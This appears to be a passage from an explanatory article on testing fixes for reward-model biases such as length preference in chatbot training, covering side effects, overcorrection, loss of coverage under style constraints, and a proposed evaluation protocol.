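All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so every score from that test set is identical, even if the testers know the true quality of every reply in it. Adding more kinds of test pairs doesn't help, because they don't show what the trained chatbot writes. Measuring only the length of the chatbot's replies isn't enough either, because length falls by the same amount in every row. A tester has to measure quality and the other styles in those replies.

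Lamparth and colleagues also prove that these measurements are sufficient to tell the four outcomes apart, though this follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. As a partial shortcut, if the test replies come from the starting chatbot itself, a tester who knows β can estimate what training would do by weighting each reply by exp(reward/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours replies that the starting chatbot rarely writes.

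Accuracy at picking the better reply also ignores the size of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model ranks all replies as before, but training behaves as if β had doubled. In the earlier example with a small bonus for lists, halving the scores would by itself reduce lists from 88% of replies to 73%. The correction would seem to have partly worked, although the reward model would still score lists higher every time.

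A test of a published correction for length bias shows a similar gap in real reward models. The correction estimates how scores rise with length over a large set of replies and subtracts that trend. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and had each choose the best of 64 replies to every prompt. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among replies to the *same* prompt, which the model has to choose between, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five models switched from favouring longer replies to favouring shorter ones.

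The effect on the chosen replies was small. The corrected reward models' choices won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-adjusted comparisons against the uncorrected models' choices. On school mathematics, one model's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%. An alternative method from *One Bias After Another* did better, winning more than half the comparisons with four of the five reward models and 46.2% with the fifth. The two papers share three authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

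### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none had reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the new tests of 64 replies, not the original papers. Another twelve reported better replies after training but didn't measure enough other styles to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate how the correction affected the quality of a trained chatbot's replies.

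The twelve include the methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues. Some of the twelve recorded length or refusals, but none of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained chatbot's replies, even though a length penalty is likely to affect it.

The 30 fixes may still have worked. The standard is strict because it requires evidence that no other overrated style changed, and most of these researchers were asking a narrower question. A method that clearly improves replies may be worth using even if it also adds a few exclamation marks. But a developer who adopts one of these methods can't rely on the original paper to rule out side effects.

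### Reward models that now penalise length

A correction can also go too far. To test for this, *One Bias After Another* used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being more or less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a right answer of similar length (171 words) and a wordy right answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should pick the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is short or wordy.

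All five reward models showed a length bias, but not all in the same direction. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, and often picked the right answer when it was wordy. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long replies, did worse when the right answer was wordy and sometimes preferred a short wrong one. A rater might reasonably dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem, but should still rate it above a wrong one.

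The direction of the bias also depends on the task. In tests by Lamparth and colleagues, three of the four newer reward models still gave somewhat higher scores to longer replies on AlpacaEval's general instructions. Subtracting the same length effect on every task would therefore overcorrect some tasks and undercorrect others.

Balancing the training data can also overcorrect. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* tested a reward model whose preference data had been balanced by length. Its overall accuracy fell by 3.2 points, and its failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people had preferred the longer reply. A chatbot trained with it wrote 125 tokens on average, down from 198 before this training, compared with 261 with the uncorrected reward model. A judge model rated its replies worse in 45% of comparisons and better in 25%.

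### Replies that comply but cover less

Following a style request can itself have a cost that compliance tests don't detect. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven chatbots 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail. They sent each one with no constraint and with eight different constraints, such as avoiding commas, bullet points or the word "the". Judge models then saw the replies with and without the constraint side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic, from 1 to 10. These are the changes in the ratings by GPT-4o for four of the chatbots:

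| Chatbot | Average of all eight constraints | No commas | No bullets or lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | −17.4% | −23.5% | −2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.9% | −31.0% | −16.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | −31.0% | −42.1% | −15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −48.1% | −71.0% | −18.4% |

The percentages are drops in the ratings, not in the amount of information. Llama's 31.0%, for example, is a drop from 8.95 to 6.17. Ten people with scientific training, who didn't know which replies had a constraint, also rated the replies of the three open chatbots in the table and found similar drops in coverage. Llama and Qwen obeyed the constraints about 95% of the time, so a compliance test would have passed nearly all of their replies.

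Banning bullets was the most ordinary of these requests and the least harmful in all four chatbots. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in some of the unconstrained replies and checked which ones reappeared under each constraint. With bullets banned, replies were 89% as long but contained only 58% of the claims. This probably overstates the loss, because a second unconstrained reply would also omit some of the first one's claims and add others, and the study doesn't report that baseline.

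Some other realistic requests did more harm. When the researchers told Qwen not to open with phrases such as "Certainly!", its replies shrank from 448 words to 113 and its coverage rating fell by 40%. Llama's rating fell by 18%.

The chatbots could often do better by answering freely first and then rewriting the answer without commas or without "the". Llama's replies kept 96% of their original length this way, compared with 49% when it had the constraint from the start. Mistral improved from 52% to 91% and Qwen from 13% to 59%. The rewriting prompt also told them to stay comprehensive, which the original prompt hadn't, so the extra step may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a user who gets a thin answer after banning bullets could try asking for the content first and the layout afterwards.

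The strongest current models may not lose as much. The largest open model in the study was Llama 3.3 70B, and the only commercial one was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Size didn't help within the study, since Llama 3.3 70B lost 34.7%, more than the 8B version. But Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which commercial models largely kept their accuracy when answering in strict data formats. The *MA-Bench* results for GPT-6 Astra are also more encouraging. Under a word limit, it cut its planning briefs by two thirds and lost only an eighth of its score. But a word limit is a different constraint from a ban on commas, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with current models to find out how much they lose.

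### A protocol for checking a fix

Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in the trained chatbot's own replies. For default styles, a tester can combine these measurements with balanced requests. Before training, the tester should write down which styles to measure and how large a change would matter. A reasonable list includes length, bullets, bold text, dashes, exclamation marks, hedges, refusals, and giving up a right answer when the user objects.

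The comparison needs a version of the chatbot from before training, one trained without the fix and one trained with it. The version trained without the fix is necessary because training changes styles even without the fix. If it were left out, a tester would blame the length penalty for all of Gemma's extra exclamation marks. Each kind of training also needs several runs, because more replies from a single run don't show how much results vary between runs.

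All versions then answer the same varied prompts in new conversations, once without a style request and once with each of two opposite requests. For hedging, the prompts should include questions the chatbot nearly always gets right and questions it often gets wrong. Here are some invented results for a fix meant to shorten replies:

| | Trained without the fix | Trained with the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
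| Words, no request | 400 | 250 |
| Words when asked for 100 | 180 | 130 |
| Words when asked for 300 | 340 | 290 |
| Replies with bullets, no request | 60% | 61% |
| Hedged answers, known questions | 20% | 10% |
| Hedged answers, uncertain questions | 60% | 30% |
| Right answers, uncertain questions | 50% | 50% |

The fix shortened the model's default reply length but didn't make it more responsive to length requests. Responsiveness, which is half the difference between the reply lengths after the two requests, is 80 words in both columns. A test that used only requests for 100 words would still show better compliance, because the replies are shorter overall. Hedging on uncertain questions has also halved, with no gain in accuracy. If hedged and unhedged answers are equally likely to be right, the share of these questions that get a wrong answer with no warning has risen from 20% to 35%.

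Accuracy tests should include questions that the chatbot answers in its own words, because multiple-choice scores can stay level while those answers get worse. To check coverage, judges should see the old and new replies side by side. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that Llama's replies dropped by an average of 3.5% under the constraints when a judge model rated them one at a time, compared with 23.4% when it saw them side by side. Part of that difference may come from what the judge was asked to rate, which was clarity and helpfulness in one case and thoroughness in the other. The judge should also be independent of the reward model used in training, or it may share the same biases.

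If quality falls, the tester can repeat the training with weaker versions of the fix. If one of them works better than no fix, the original was too strong. If none does, the fix is probably removing something useful, such as the extra detail in longer replies. Repeating the test with a different starting chatbot is also worthwhile, because the same fix can succeed with one and fail with another.

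Measuring many styles produces false alarms. With ten independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when nothing has. Retesting any apparent change on new prompts will remove most of these false alarms. Testers can also miss a change in a style they didn't think to measure, such as how often the model mentions goblins, so they should also read a sample of old and new replies.
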